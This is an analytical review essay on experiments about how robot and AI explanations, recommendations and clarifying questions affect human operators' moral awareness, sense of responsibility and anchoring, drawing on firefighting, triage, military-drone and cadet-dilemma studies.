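Explaining potential consequences also led to more takeovers at most of the lower scores, including with the less autonomous robot. These extra takeovers were unnecessary by the researchers' threshold of 4.2, so the explanation seems to have increased both hits and false alarms. The rise above 4.1 suggests that volunteers also became better at recognizing when a takeover was needed, but the published results don't include d′, which would show whether they did.

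### Does taking over show moral awareness?

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that a suitable explanation can raise people's moral awareness so that they take responsibility. They inferred this awareness from takeovers and interviews rather than measuring it separately. But volunteers may also take over because they doubt the robot's competence, or because they are bored when it makes four out of five decisions itself.

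Distrust probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Volunteers who saw potential consequences didn't report significantly less trust in the robot, or less agreement with its allocations, than the others did. They seem to have wanted to make certain decisions themselves without thinking badly of the robot. This is consistent with greater moral awareness, although the study could have missed a moderate drop in trust.

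Leaving a decision with the robot doesn't show that an operator was unaware either. In the interviews, people who hadn't intervened mostly described the robot as competent, predictable and ethical. Some of them may have noticed that lives were at stake and concluded that the robot was handling it, but a count of takeovers can't distinguish them from people who didn't notice.

In the interviews, volunteers who saw potential consequences cited control and responsibility five times as reasons for taking over, and those who saw feature contributions cited them four times. Those with the plain message gave other reasons, such as safety and the robot's abilities. If talk of responsibility is a sign of moral awareness, feature contributions raised awareness nearly as much as potential consequences did, yet they did not lead to more takeovers. But there were only 22 interviews across three groups,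 so one or two different answers could change these findings.

One volunteer who had seen potential consequences explained that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". This remark may not show moral awareness, because the robot used the word "sensitive" next to a score on every volunteer's screen. The volunteer may have been following a personal rule about high scores without thinking about a victim or a firefighter.

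However, the score can't have been enough by itself, because volunteers with the plain message didn't take over more decisions as it rose. One of them said they hadn't understood how the robot calculated the sensitivity, so they had judged each situation for themselves. Perhaps a 4.5 out of 6 means little to an operator until they read what the consequences could be. Researchers could test this by removing the score from some messages. If listing potential consequences still led to more takeovers at sensitive moments, volunteers must have recognised those moments from the content.

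The task leaves room for another interpretation. Volunteers learned guidelines for each kind of decision, such as when conditions were safe enough to send in a firefighter. Some of the questions during the pauses were about what one should decide in a given situation, and these had one correct answer. Someone who takes over a rescue decision to make sure the team follows the guideline is conscientious, but they may be thinking about the guideline rather than the people it protects.

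Verhagen and colleagues consulted experts in 2024 about how to measure meaningful human control. One result was that a team's outcomes are not enough, because the reasons behind them determine the level of control. The 2025 experiment has plenty of data on what volunteers did but rather little on their reasons. A more direct approach would be to pause the simulation after a decision and ask volunteers who could be harmed and who is responsible. The experiment's pauses mainly tested whether volunteers remembered facts about the fire and understood how the robot worked.

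### Why the control score did not change

The researchers expected potential consequences to raise meaningful human control as well, and they found no significant effect. The way they calculated the score explains part of this. They measured five things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how much control volunteers felt they had
- how well they knew the situation
- how well they understood the robot
- how often they intervened, or refrained from intervening, when they should
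- how responsible they held themselves and the robot for bad outcomes

A volunteer's final score is the lowest of their five values. If the values are 0.7, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.5. An explanation that raised the fourth value from 0.6 to 0.9 would not change the score.

Using the lowest value as the score is reasonable, because an operator who feels responsible but has no idea what the robot is doing isn't in control, and a high value on one measure shouldn't make up for a low value on another. But this method makes the score insensitive to most improvements. How well volunteers intervened was the lowest value in only about 10% of cases, so better interventions could seldom raise the score. Understanding of the robot was the lowest in 39% of cases. It was measured partly with questions about which victim the robot had found in which office, and there is no reason to expect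 a list of potential consequences to help volunteers answer those.

The question about responsibility comes closest to measuring moral awareness, but Verhagen and colleagues used its answers only in the overall score. Comparing those answers between explanations would reveal more about moral awareness than the overall score does.

Greater moral awareness could even have lowered the score for felt control. To measure felt control, the researchers asked volunteers whether they had felt uncomfortable during some decisions and whether they had made decisions they wouldn't want to make in real life. The researchers appear to have counted agreement as a lack of control. But someone who realises that a firefighter may die because of their order ought to feel uncomfortable. Among volunteers who saw potential consequences, felt control was the lowest value in 24% of cases, compared with about 17%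 and 16% in the other two groups. The researchers attribute this to the extra mental effort of making more decisions. The explanation was also more or less meant to make the decisions weigh more heavily on volunteers, and this may also have lowered their felt control.

### What other measures of control pick up

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used almost the same statements about discomfort and reluctance, but to measure moral load, or how much people have to grapple with moral considerations. Their 21 participants, who had no medical background, played doctors in a simulated pandemic with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. The study took place in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that real hospitals would soon have to turn patients away.

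Participants each assigned care to four sets of 16 patients, working alone on the first set. On the other three, in random order, an artificial agent advised them, split the patients with them, or made all the decisions according to instructions they had given beforehand. The researchers varied the agent's role but not its explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations work, but it does show what different measures of control detect.

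Moral load was lower when the agent made all the decisions than in any of the other three conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other. Participants felt about as much moral load when they shared the task with an agent as when they did everything themselves. This supports designs in which the operator makes only some of the decisions, such as the firefighting robot, although a study with 21 participants could easily fail to detect a moderate drop in moral load.

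The study also measured three kinds of control, including *subjective control*, which is whether people feel in control and are content with the decisions afterwards. Neither feeling in control nor contentment differed significantly between the conditions, although the paper's abstract says that participants could exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the work. Participants rated their control fairly high overall, but some told the experimenter that they worried about whether they had done the right thing, so the ratings evidently didn't capture all of their experience.

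*Normative control* means that the team's decisions follow the official guidelines. An experienced ambulance nurse judged beforehand which decisions would comply for each patient. Only 54% of the decisions made complied. Compliance was highest when the participant and the agent shared the patients and lowest when the participant worked alone, although working alone was not significantly worse than leaving everything to the agent. But the nurse judged each patient without considering how many beds were free. A participant who kept a severely ill but fit patient out of intensive care, to save the bed for someone in a worse state, was therefore counted as breaking the guidelines, even if the choice was thoughtful.

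*Moral control* is whether a person's decisions match their own values. Participants first said whether age, gender, family situation and profession should affect who gets a bed. The researchers then scored each decision +1 if it fitted these answers, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it did neither. The four conditions had average scores between −0.22 and 0.12, and overall the score did not differ significantly from zero. Participants' stated values did not predict their decisions, even when they worked alone.

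Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that a few direct questions don't make people think deeply enough about their values. If they are right, the triage agent that decides which patients to leave to the doctor may be applying values that the doctor doesn't act on, because it relies on a very similar questionnaire.

### Decisions missed and explanations left unread

In the experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, volunteers took over an average of only 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot kept even though their sensitivity was at least 4.2. The standard deviation was 30 percentage points, so some people must have taken over most of these decisions and many others few or none. Although the effect looks promising in a comparison of explanations, the robot still made most of the sensitive decisions across all three groups combined.

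Many volunteers may not have realised how much the robot was deciding. Only 38 of the 72 (53%) noticed a difference between the two robots, although one handed over nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. This may be a sign that people want to be more involved, as the researchers believe, but a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the other 34 volunteers noticed no difference on which to base a preference.

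Explanations can also fail because nobody reads them, as van der Waa and colleagues observed in their triage study with seven health professionals. Four had experience of triage as volunteers, and three worked in hospitals. Working alone, they first assigned care to 16 patients. They then handled further sets with an agent that advised them, one that divided the patients between itself and them, and one that decided everything. One participant missed the round in which the agent divided the patients because of a technical problem. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them about each round.

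Most of the professionals made little use of the explanations. Patients kept arriving and got worse while they waited, and one professional said "all that text took too much time to read". In the round where patients were divided between the professional and the agent, two professionals left patients with the agent without looking at its explanations because they thought reading would harm their performance. When the agent decided everything, one calculated that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients.

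Yet afterwards they all considered the explanations useful, so asking operators only whether they valued explanations would have been misleading. The professionals rated the simulation as fairly realistic, about 76 out of 100, but two found the pace too fast, and thinking aloud may have left them even less time to read. The researchers also suspect that the professionals trusted the agent too much to see any need to check it. That would be worrying, because the explanations were partly meant to prevent such trust.

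When the professionals did ask for an explanation, it was usually because the agent's decision differed from theirs. They had already formed a view of the patient, so the explanation could help them understand the agent but came too late to alert them to the decision. An operator who hasn't noticed a moral decision has no such disagreement and so no reason to ask. To raise moral awareness, at least part of the explanation has to appear without a request, as it did in the firefighting experiment, and be quick to take in.

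One way to save reading time is to give less detail as operators gain experience. Ibanez's (2024) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time influence human supervision...?*, tested this in a similar firefighting simulation by comparing explanations that gradually became more abstract with ones that stayed the same. She found no significant difference in how 40 students supervised the robot or how much they trusted it. Shorter explanations may therefore do no harm, but with about 20 people in each group, only a very large difference would probably have shown up.

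### What did people choose after taking over?

A volunteer might read that the firefighters could be injured or die, take over the rescue decision and keep the crew outside. The volunteer may have weighed the risk carefully, or the explanation may have frightened them into caution. Verhagen and colleagues did not compare how often each group sent the crew in, so their results don't directly show whether the explanations biased the choice.

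The number of victims rescued provides some indirect evidence. All volunteers saved at least 82% of the victims, most saved everyone, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Critically injured victims needed firefighters to rescue them, so the list of dangers can't have led many volunteers to refuse every rescue. But the researchers had designed the task so that nearly everyone could complete it, so the results could not differ much. Mistakes also had little effect, because firefighters who entered in dangerous conditions turned back unharmed. An explanation could have made volunteers delay rescues or send crews in too readily without affecting the final count.

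The health professionals in the triage study described how the agent affected their choices, although in that round it gave them advice as well as explanations. If the advice agreed with their first opinion, they took it as confirmation. If it differed, many saw this as a sign to change their decision. The researchers had based the advice on the answers of their ten non-experts, who had assigned care as if there were enough beds for everyone, but the health professionals assumed that it reflected what doctors in general would do. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best".

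One professional gave this assumption about other doctors as a reason for ignoring the explanations. Reading them might not have corrected his mistake, because they didn't identify whose answers they were based on. Van der Waa and colleagues relied on what the professionals said about themselves and didn't measure how often they changed a decision or whether patients did worse as a result.

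## Do a robot's words change the moral choice itself?

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues tested whether a robot's advice changes people's moral decisions by asking 62 US military cadets for a decision, showing them a message from the robot, and asking again (*Robots in the moral loop*, 2025).

### Two opposite recommendations

For three months, the cadets took part in command-and-control exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly gave 41 cadets a humanoid robot as their assistant and 21 a human. At the end, each cadet had to decide who should die in an imaginary war:

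| Option | Who dies | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, none of the civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few of the civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | Soldiers and civilians in balance | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few of the soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, none of the soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after reading a recommendation from their assistant to minimise total deaths, which favours option 5. They chose for the last time after reading the opposite recommendation, which favours option 1: to minimise civilian deaths even though more soldiers would die.

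After the advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was about the same for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). After the advice to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and six other cadets changed for the first time. All 34 moved towards fewer civilian deaths. Some test statistics differ between the paper's text and a table, so these counts are safer to rely on.

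Neither recommendation added any facts, because the options already showed the approximate death tolls. The experiment is therefore close to the mirrored test, except that the same people saw both versions, one after the other.

Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values after going along with advice. They also report that nearly half of the 30 made a lasting change, since 14 ended with a different answer from the one they started with. But only one cadet in the whole study ended up less protective of civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of those 14 must have ended up more protective, the opposite of the first recommendation. The cadets were most likely still influenced by the recommendation they had just read.

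The fixed order makes it hard to tell a rebound from compliance. Most cadets leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, and the last recommendation matched that preference. If half the cadets had received the recommendations in reverse order, a rebound would have moved them back towards protecting civilians even though the last advice was to minimise total deaths.

The researchers also had no group that answered again without advice. People sometimes change their minds when asked twice, but that alone would hardly move so many cadets one way and then back. A more serious possibility is that the cadets, who took part as members of a course, read each recommendation as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

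The figures for the robot and the human are similar, but the groups were so small that the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points, too wide to conclude that the two are equally persuasive. The three months of teamwork may not have mattered much. No group received the advice from a stranger for comparison, and one cadet with a human assistant wrote "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the study's name for the assistant.

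### What the cadets thought they were doing

The researchers asked the cadets to explain their choices after each recommendation. Cadets wrote that they were simply following their assistant in at most 8% of the answers. Some cadets in the robot group were openly suspicious, and one wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", but that group changed its answers about as often as the other. Surveys that Tossell and colleagues cite also find that many people doubt whether AI can understand morality and would rather ask a human, but survey answers may be a poor guide to what people do when given a recommendation.

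Tossell and colleagues conclude that the cadets came to weigh the moral considerations differently rather than obeying blindly. The cadets' explanations are consistent with this but can't prove it. The recommendation to minimise total deaths already contains a reason, so a cadet who deferred to the robot and a cadet who found the reason convincing could both write that option 5 has the fewest deaths.

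Some cadets did more than defer to the robot. One moved only part of the way toward its view, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". The median answer rose from option 2 to option 3, the first option that lowers the death toll by a million. Many cadets may have decided that saving a million lives was worth some civilian deaths, but that going further wasn't. But cadets who compromised between their own view and the robot's would have given similar answers.

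The cadets' explanations show which considerations were on their minds, and cadets tended to write about whatever the robot had just brought up. In the robot group, 20 cadets mentioned reducing deaths or achieving the mission after the first recommendation, but only 9 did after the second, while the number who mentioned a duty to protect civilians rose from 14 to 24.

Suppose the firefighting robot's explanation makes no recommendation and reports only how many people are likely to die under each option. It would still draw the operator's attention to the same consideration as the advice to minimise total deaths. The operator might become more aware of the numbers and less aware of, say, an agreement with the crew. An overall measure of moral awareness could then rise even though the operator had overlooked something important.

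### Aggressive and cautious machines

Each cadet in Tossell's experiment made one decision about an entire war. The cadets in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), an experiment linked to Belgium's Royal Military Academy, played drone operators and made many smaller decisions. They had to decide whether to attack, considering whether an enemy was present and how likely the attack was to cause collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations.

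Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) used such a task in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, a paper from the same line of research. They showed 31 cadets a grid of 2,500 cells that represented a radar screen. A hundred cells each stood for a group of ten allies, and about two-thirds of the screens also contained an enemy. If the cadet did not attack, the enemy would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy, but probably also harm any allies fewer than five empty cells away.

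This scenario is closer to the burning office than Tossell's war is. The operator's order may kill people on their own side, and holding back also leads to deaths. If an aggressive AI recommends attacking and a conservative one would hold fire in the same situation, the facts on the screen can't explain any difference in people's choices.

The cadets in the 2025 study also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. A recommendation may therefore weaken an operator's sense of responsibility for the decision, even when the advice is cautious.

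A less direct measure gave a different result. People tend to feel that less time passes between an action and its effect when they act voluntarily, so researchers ask them to estimate the interval. By this measure, the cadets had a stronger sense of causing the outcome when the situation was morally difficult. The findings are compatible because one is about the kind of situation and the other is about working with an AI. Someone can feel clearly that they fired the missile and still think the machine that suggested it is partly to blame.

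*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, added time pressure and some obviously wrong recommendations. Military cadets and officers again played drone operators. With AI support, they became more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Time pressure did not make this worse. That is mildly reassuring for fire services, where operators are usually short of time, but one simulation can't rule out that time pressure would increase over-reliance in a real emergency, such as a building collapse. Participants felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but they seem to have adjusted their sense of responsibility when its recommendation was wrong.

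A machine can also be biased in ways that are not obvious. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a Radboud University thesis, people triaged patients during a pandemic with help from either a biased or an unbiased agent, neither of which explained its advice. The participants did not resist the biased agent's influence or correct for the biased results. They were in a similar position to Herbert with his hiring software.

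This experiment can't show what difference explanations would have made, because no group received any. Explanations might have revealed the bias, but only to participants who read them.

Results from military settings may also apply poorly to fires. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Air Force cadets and civilian students operated a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and decided whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They were less willing to do so when the one person had a higher social "value", and this effect was much weaker on a firefighting mission than on a military one. No AI advised them, so the study did not test whether operators at a fire are easier or harder to influence. But if the setting changes which features of a dilemma affect people's choices, it may also change which recommendations they find acceptable.

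### How a question can weaken a norm

A robot can influence moral judgement without recommending anything. Suppose the operator tells it to guide the crew up the stairs. There are two staircases, both hotter than the limit for crew entry, and the robot asks, "The north stairs or the south stairs?" The question contains no false statement, but it makes going up sound acceptable.

Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested a less dramatic case on 58 people in the United States, recruited online. The participants watched a video in which a humanoid robot told a person that a colleague's experiment had been running on a computer all night. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and how permissible the robot would consider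 it.

In the next video, half the viewers saw the person tell the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw the person tell it to knock "the computer" over. There were two computers, so in both cases the robot asked whether the person meant the left one or the right one. The viewers then gave their ratings again.

At first, viewers thought knocking over a computer was clearly wrong, with an average rating of roughly 2. Those who then saw the robot ask which one to knock over became more accepting of it than those who saw it ask which one to inspect. The difference between the groups' changes was about one standard deviation, with a 95% credible interval from about 0.5 to 1.6. Viewers also came to think the robot would find the action more permissible, and this effect was about as large. Jackson and Williams report Bayes factors of about 310 and 330, meaning the data were over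 300 times more likely if the question had such an effect than if it had none.

The reason may lie in how people normally talk to each other. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a conversation assume the others are being cooperative. A cooperative speaker asks only for information they need. A robot that was going to refuse anyway would not need to know which computer the person meant, so listeners infer that it is willing to knock over at least one. Robots ask such questions because their software resolves ambiguous words before it checks whether an order is acceptable.

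The 2019 experiment can't show that the robot's question alone changed people's minds. The orders in the two videos also differed, and seeing a person calmly tell a robot to knock over a computer might have had the same effect even if the robot had said nothing. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this, and add that the ratings may have risen because viewers had encountered the idea more than once. They measured opinions straight after a short video, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people do.

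It is also unclear what viewers inferred. Jackson and Williams suggest that they may have decided that damaging important equipment was acceptable, or that the computers weren't important. If they decided the computers weren't important, the robot misled them about a fact, and it could undo the effect by pointing out that the experiment was still running. If they decided the damage was acceptable, they changed their moral standard without being given a reason, and a factual correction might not change it back.

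The result seems to hold for different kinds of presentation. In earlier studies, people who only read a conversation with a robot and imagined taking part reacted much as people who watched the videos did. Perhaps just overhearing such a question is enough to produce the effect, which in a fire service could extend to everyone listening on the radio.

Jackson and Williams propose that a robot should simulate each possible meaning of an order before it asks anything, checking for forbidden actions or results and for anything it can't do. If several meanings pass, it asks only about those. If just one passes, it says it assumes the person meant that one and starts work. If none pass, it explains why. In their experiment, this approach appeared to reduce both problems. Since the approach changes only the robot's reply, this is some evidence that the reply matters and not just the order.

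With this solution, if only the north stairs are above the threshold, the firefighting robot would assume that the operator meant the south stairs and start guiding the crew there. But the operator may know that the victim is at the top of the north stairs and may have decided that the risk is justified. The robot would then have made part of the moral decision itself by ruling out the north stairs. It would do better to report that the north stairs are above the threshold and ask which stairs the operator means.

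Jackson and Williams also planned to study questions that draw attention to a norm, such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" Such a question may raise moral awareness, but it also nudges the operator away from one option. To avoid bias at a fire, a robot that would ask "Do you really want to send the crew in?" would also need to ask a comparable question of an operator who was about to leave the victim behind.

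Tone may matter as well. *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* (Jackson and Williams) describes an experiment in which a robot refused orders with varying degrees of politeness. People found the robot too harsh when it bluntly refused a fairly harmless order, and not harsh enough when it politely refused a worse one. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports on a later study in which people's trust in an AI adviser depended on how well its communication style fitted the severity of the situation. These results concern people's opinion of the machine, not their decisions. But if people expect a robot's tone to match the stakes, they may also use it to judge the stakes. For example, an operator might underestimate the danger to the crew because the robot described it in a calm voice.

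None of this shows that robots have an especially strong influence on people. Jackson and Williams point out that their studies of clarifying questions did not compare robots with humans. A human colleague who asked which computer to knock over might well have had a bigger effect.

### The recommendation or the reasons?

Researchers were already studying moral advice from AI before Tossell's experiment. *ChatGPT statements can influence users' moral judgments*, a news report on a study in *Scientific Reports*, says the chatbot's statements influenced people's responses to moral dilemmas and suggests that users may underestimate this influence. Holbrook, Holman and Clingo (2024) studied robot advice in simulated decisions about whether to kill, and Tossell and colleagues cite their work as part of the evidence that artificial agents can shift people's moral judgements and behaviour. Whether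 people respond to the machine's verdict or to its arguments matters for the design of explanations.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a University of Regensburg dissertation, comes closer to this question because the advice in its first study included some explanation, not just an instruction. People read nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone for the benefit of others. Deontological advice, which appeals to duties and rules, made them more likely to choose the deontological option. Utilitarian advice had little effect. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no meaningful difference.

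In the second study, people faced 20 everyday dilemmas, and both altruistic and selfish advice influenced their decisions. In the third, people received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. They mostly followed the advice when the two agreed. When the two disagreed, the content of the advice and how helpful people found it guided their decisions, rather than who gave it. In the fourth study, people decided before receiving advice. Many changed their decision when the advice opposed it, particularly those who had made a utilitarian choice in a dilemma about sacrifice.

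Wolff interprets these results as evidence that people use advice as a shortcut to save the effort of thinking a decision through. This would explain why the source hardly matters. It fits less well with the first study, where utilitarian advice had little effect, because a pure shortcut should work equally well in both directions. People apparently paid at least some attention to the content of the advice. Perhaps they accepted advice that appealed to a rule they already believed in and ignored advice to break it, possibly without examining the arguments.

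About half of Tossell's cadets did change their answer in response to utilitarian advice, possibly because their options allowed a small change. They could move one step towards fewer deaths without giving up on protecting civilians. A dilemma about sacrifice typically offers only two options, so a person who finds one unacceptable can only choose the other. An operator who must either send firefighters in or keep them out has the same problem, although real fire officers can often wait for more equipment or send in a smaller crew.

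Neither Wolff's studies nor Tossell's can separate the effect of the reasons from that of the recommendation. Wolff varied the difficulty of the dilemmas, how close people were to those affected, and whether the advice came before or after the decision. In Tossell's studies, the advice to the cadets differed in both its aim and its recommendation. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers have to vary them while keeping the recommendation the same, or give reasons without a recommendation.

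The earlier drone study's design comes closer to this. Salatino and colleagues had cadets work without help, with a system that gave them information about enemies and the risk to allies, and with one that recommended a decision. They expected more attacks as the system took on a larger role. In their summary, they conclude only that the set-up suits further research on how autonomous systems affect moral decisions. They also cite an older experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which people made fewer correct decisions with a highly reliable system that recommended decisions than with one that only provided information.

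Even in this design, more attacks in the information group would not necessarily mean bias. A grid of 2,500 cells is hard to read at a glance, and the system might help cadets see that no allies were near the enemy. Researchers could check this by separately analyzing the screens where the risk was already obvious. If the information still changed decisions there, it must have done more than help people read the grid.

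An experiment that varied only the robot's reasons could show whether operators evaluate them. Suppose, for example, that 50% of operators send the crew in when they see only the facts, and 65% do so when the robot also recommends it without giving a reason. If a strong reason raises the figure to 80% and a weak one leaves it at 65%, operators are evaluating the reasons, although the recommendation alone still sways some of them. If both raise it to 80%, operators are responding to the presence of a reason, regardless of its quality.

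A balanced explanation without a recommendation might leave the figure at 50% and still change many decisions. Some operators might realise how little time the crew has and keep them out, while others might realise that the victim can still survive and send them in. Researchers would see these changes only if they asked each operator to decide before and after the explanation, and included a group that decided twice without an explanation.

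## When do explanations anchor human judgement?

Suppose the robot reports that the burning building will stand for another 40 minutes, and the operator then notices cracks in a supporting wall. The operator starts from 40 minutes and lowers the estimate to 30. An operator who had noticed the cracks first might have guessed 15 minutes and raised that to 20 after hearing the robot's estimate. Both operators have the same information, so the ten-minute difference comes from the order in which they got it. This is anchoring, and it can happen even if the robot recommends nothing and makes no mistakes.

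### Why a first answer sticks

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people who start from a given value adjust away from it, but not far enough. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reviews later work on why this happens. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first figure that seems plausible. If the operator would find anything between 15 and 30 minutes plausible, they would stop at 30 when adjusting down from 40, and at 15 when adjusting up from 5. Stopping early can be a sensible way to trade accuracy for time, and an operator at a fire has good reason to do so. Time pressure and mental load seem to make the adjustment even smaller.

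People may also look for evidence that fits the answer they already have. After reading "40 minutes", the operator may look at the parts of the camera image where the walls are intact and decide that the cracks are only in the plaster. A list of consequences could have the same effect. If the operator first reads that the firefighters may die, the smoke and the blocked corridor may stand out more than the clear window next to the victim. More time might not help, because the operator could spend it collecting more evidence for the same answer.

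An explanation can also anchor an operator's judgement by making the robot seem competent. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites several studies in which people took an explanation as a sign of competence regardless of its content. At the fire, an operator might see a tidy list of feature contributions, conclude that the robot understands the situation, and accept its estimate of the time to collapse, even though the list doesn't explain that estimate.

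Rastogi and colleagues describe several of these biases with one equation:

odds of an answer = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's output)^β × (odds beforehand)^γ

For someone who weighs everything correctly, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring on the AI raises β above 1, clinging to an earlier belief raises γ above 1, and using the evidence selectively distorts α.

Suppose the operator wants to know whether the building will stand long enough for a rescue and initially thinks the odds are even. The cracks count 3 to 1 against it, and the robot's report counts 2 to 1 in favour. With all exponents at 1, the odds are 1/3 × 2 × 1, or 2/3, which is a 40% chance that the building will stand. If β is 2, the same evidence gives odds of 1/3 × 4 × 1, or 4/3, which is a 57% chance, so the operator now expects the building to stand.

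An operator who adjusts too little and one who is impressed by the mere presence of an explanation could both have a β of 2. Counting how often people agree with a machine therefore doesn't show why they agree.

### Could the sensitivity score be an anchor?

The robot's moral sensitivity score of 4.47 for the burning office might work as an anchor too. This is an inference from research on other numbers. Verhagen and colleagues showed the score to all their volunteers, so their experiment didn't measure what people would have thought without it.

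Anchoring seems most dangerous when the score is too low. If nobody knows how many people are inside, the decision about locating the fire source scores only 3.45. An operator who would have rated the situation 6 without help might start from 3.45, adjust up to 4.5 to account for the missing information, and leave the decision to the robot. The score doesn't favour either option, so it would mainly affect whether the operator notices that the decision is a moral one, rather than which option they choose.

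Decimals may make this worse. The 2024 survey cites a study in which people had unwarranted faith in numbers, whether or not they had a background in AI. A score of 4.47 looks like a measurement, although it comes from people's opinions.

One piece of evidence against a strong effect is that volunteers with the plain message didn't take over more decisions as the score rose.

Researchers could test this by showing operators the same fire with a randomly assigned score of either 3.0 or 5.5 and asking them how much is at stake. If the median ratings were 4 and 5, the anchoring index would be 1/2.5, or 0.4. Because the scores would be random, none of that difference could come from operators sensibly using the robot's information.

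### Does more time help?

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people move further from an AI's prediction when they have more time. They trained 47 online workers in the United States to predict whether a student would pass a class, based on ten facts such as absences and earlier failures. The workers practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was right 85% of the time. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 more students, with the AI's prediction on the screen.

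For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Disagreement with the other predictions stayed at around 10%, so extra time didn't simply make people disagree more with every prediction. But the estimate is imprecise, since the confidence interval for the trend runs from an increase of 1.5 percentage points to one of 27 over those 15 seconds.

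The workers in this experiment saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. Collins also asks, in the blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, whether the result shows a bias, and there is a good case that it does not. In a second experiment with the same task, people working alone were right about 62% of the time. If such a person has an adviser who is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the adviser is right in about 78% of their disagreements, so following the advice is the better choice. The workers went wrong largely because the researchers had overstated the AI's accuracy, which was only 58% for the 36 students. More time may have helped simply by making the workers' own judgement more reliable.

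An operator could follow a robot because it has a good record or because its answer came first. Correcting the operator's belief about the record should change their mind in the first case but might have little effect in the second.

The second experiment, with 479 people, shows that anchoring can be strong. The AI was right for 60% of the students, and people had three useful facts about each student that it lacked. Rastogi and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. People who never saw its prediction were right in 61.8% of these cases, compared with only 37.5% for people who saw it and had the same 25 seconds. There were only two possible answers, so those who saw the prediction agreed with the AI's wrong answer in the other 62.5%.

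Another group had the same time and also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was high or low. The researchers call this label an explanation because it gave people the reason they had more or less time. The label raised accuracy in these cases to 43.8%, still well below that of people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

### Explanations that come with a recommendation

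Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested proper explanations on a larger scale. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people per group completed each task. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, about as accurate as people working alone, so people would gain little by following it blindly.

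Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the logic questions. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one.

These averages combine opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People judged the reviews no more accurately even when the explanation used phrases an expert had picked as the most convincing. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 42% of those who saw explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

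The book reviews are an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on this task were easy to spot, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who caught the AI making obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less.

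Experiments from 2020 used AI systems far weaker than today's, but explanations written by language models seem to cause the same problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares such explanations with a prediction alone. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so their accuracy hardly changed. They were best at telling good predictions from bad ones when they saw no explanation, so more fluent explanations apparently don't make mistakes easier to spot. These results come from an exploratory analysis and need confirming, but they closely match the earlier pattern.

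Meta-analyses also find that people decide better with explained advice than with no advice, but that the explanation adds little or no benefit beyond the advice alone. Explanations could still do harm, because their average effect would also be small if they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

In all of these experiments, the explanation supported an answer to the question the person had to decide. The firefighting robot doesn't recommend an answer about the rescue. Its allocation is the closest thing to a recommendation, but volunteers were no more likely to accept it when shown feature contributions, and less likely when shown potential consequences. A list of consequences gives no reason to accept the allocation, and it may remind the operator why a human should decide. So the finding that explanations make people accept advice probably applies mainly to explanations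 that defend a particular answer.

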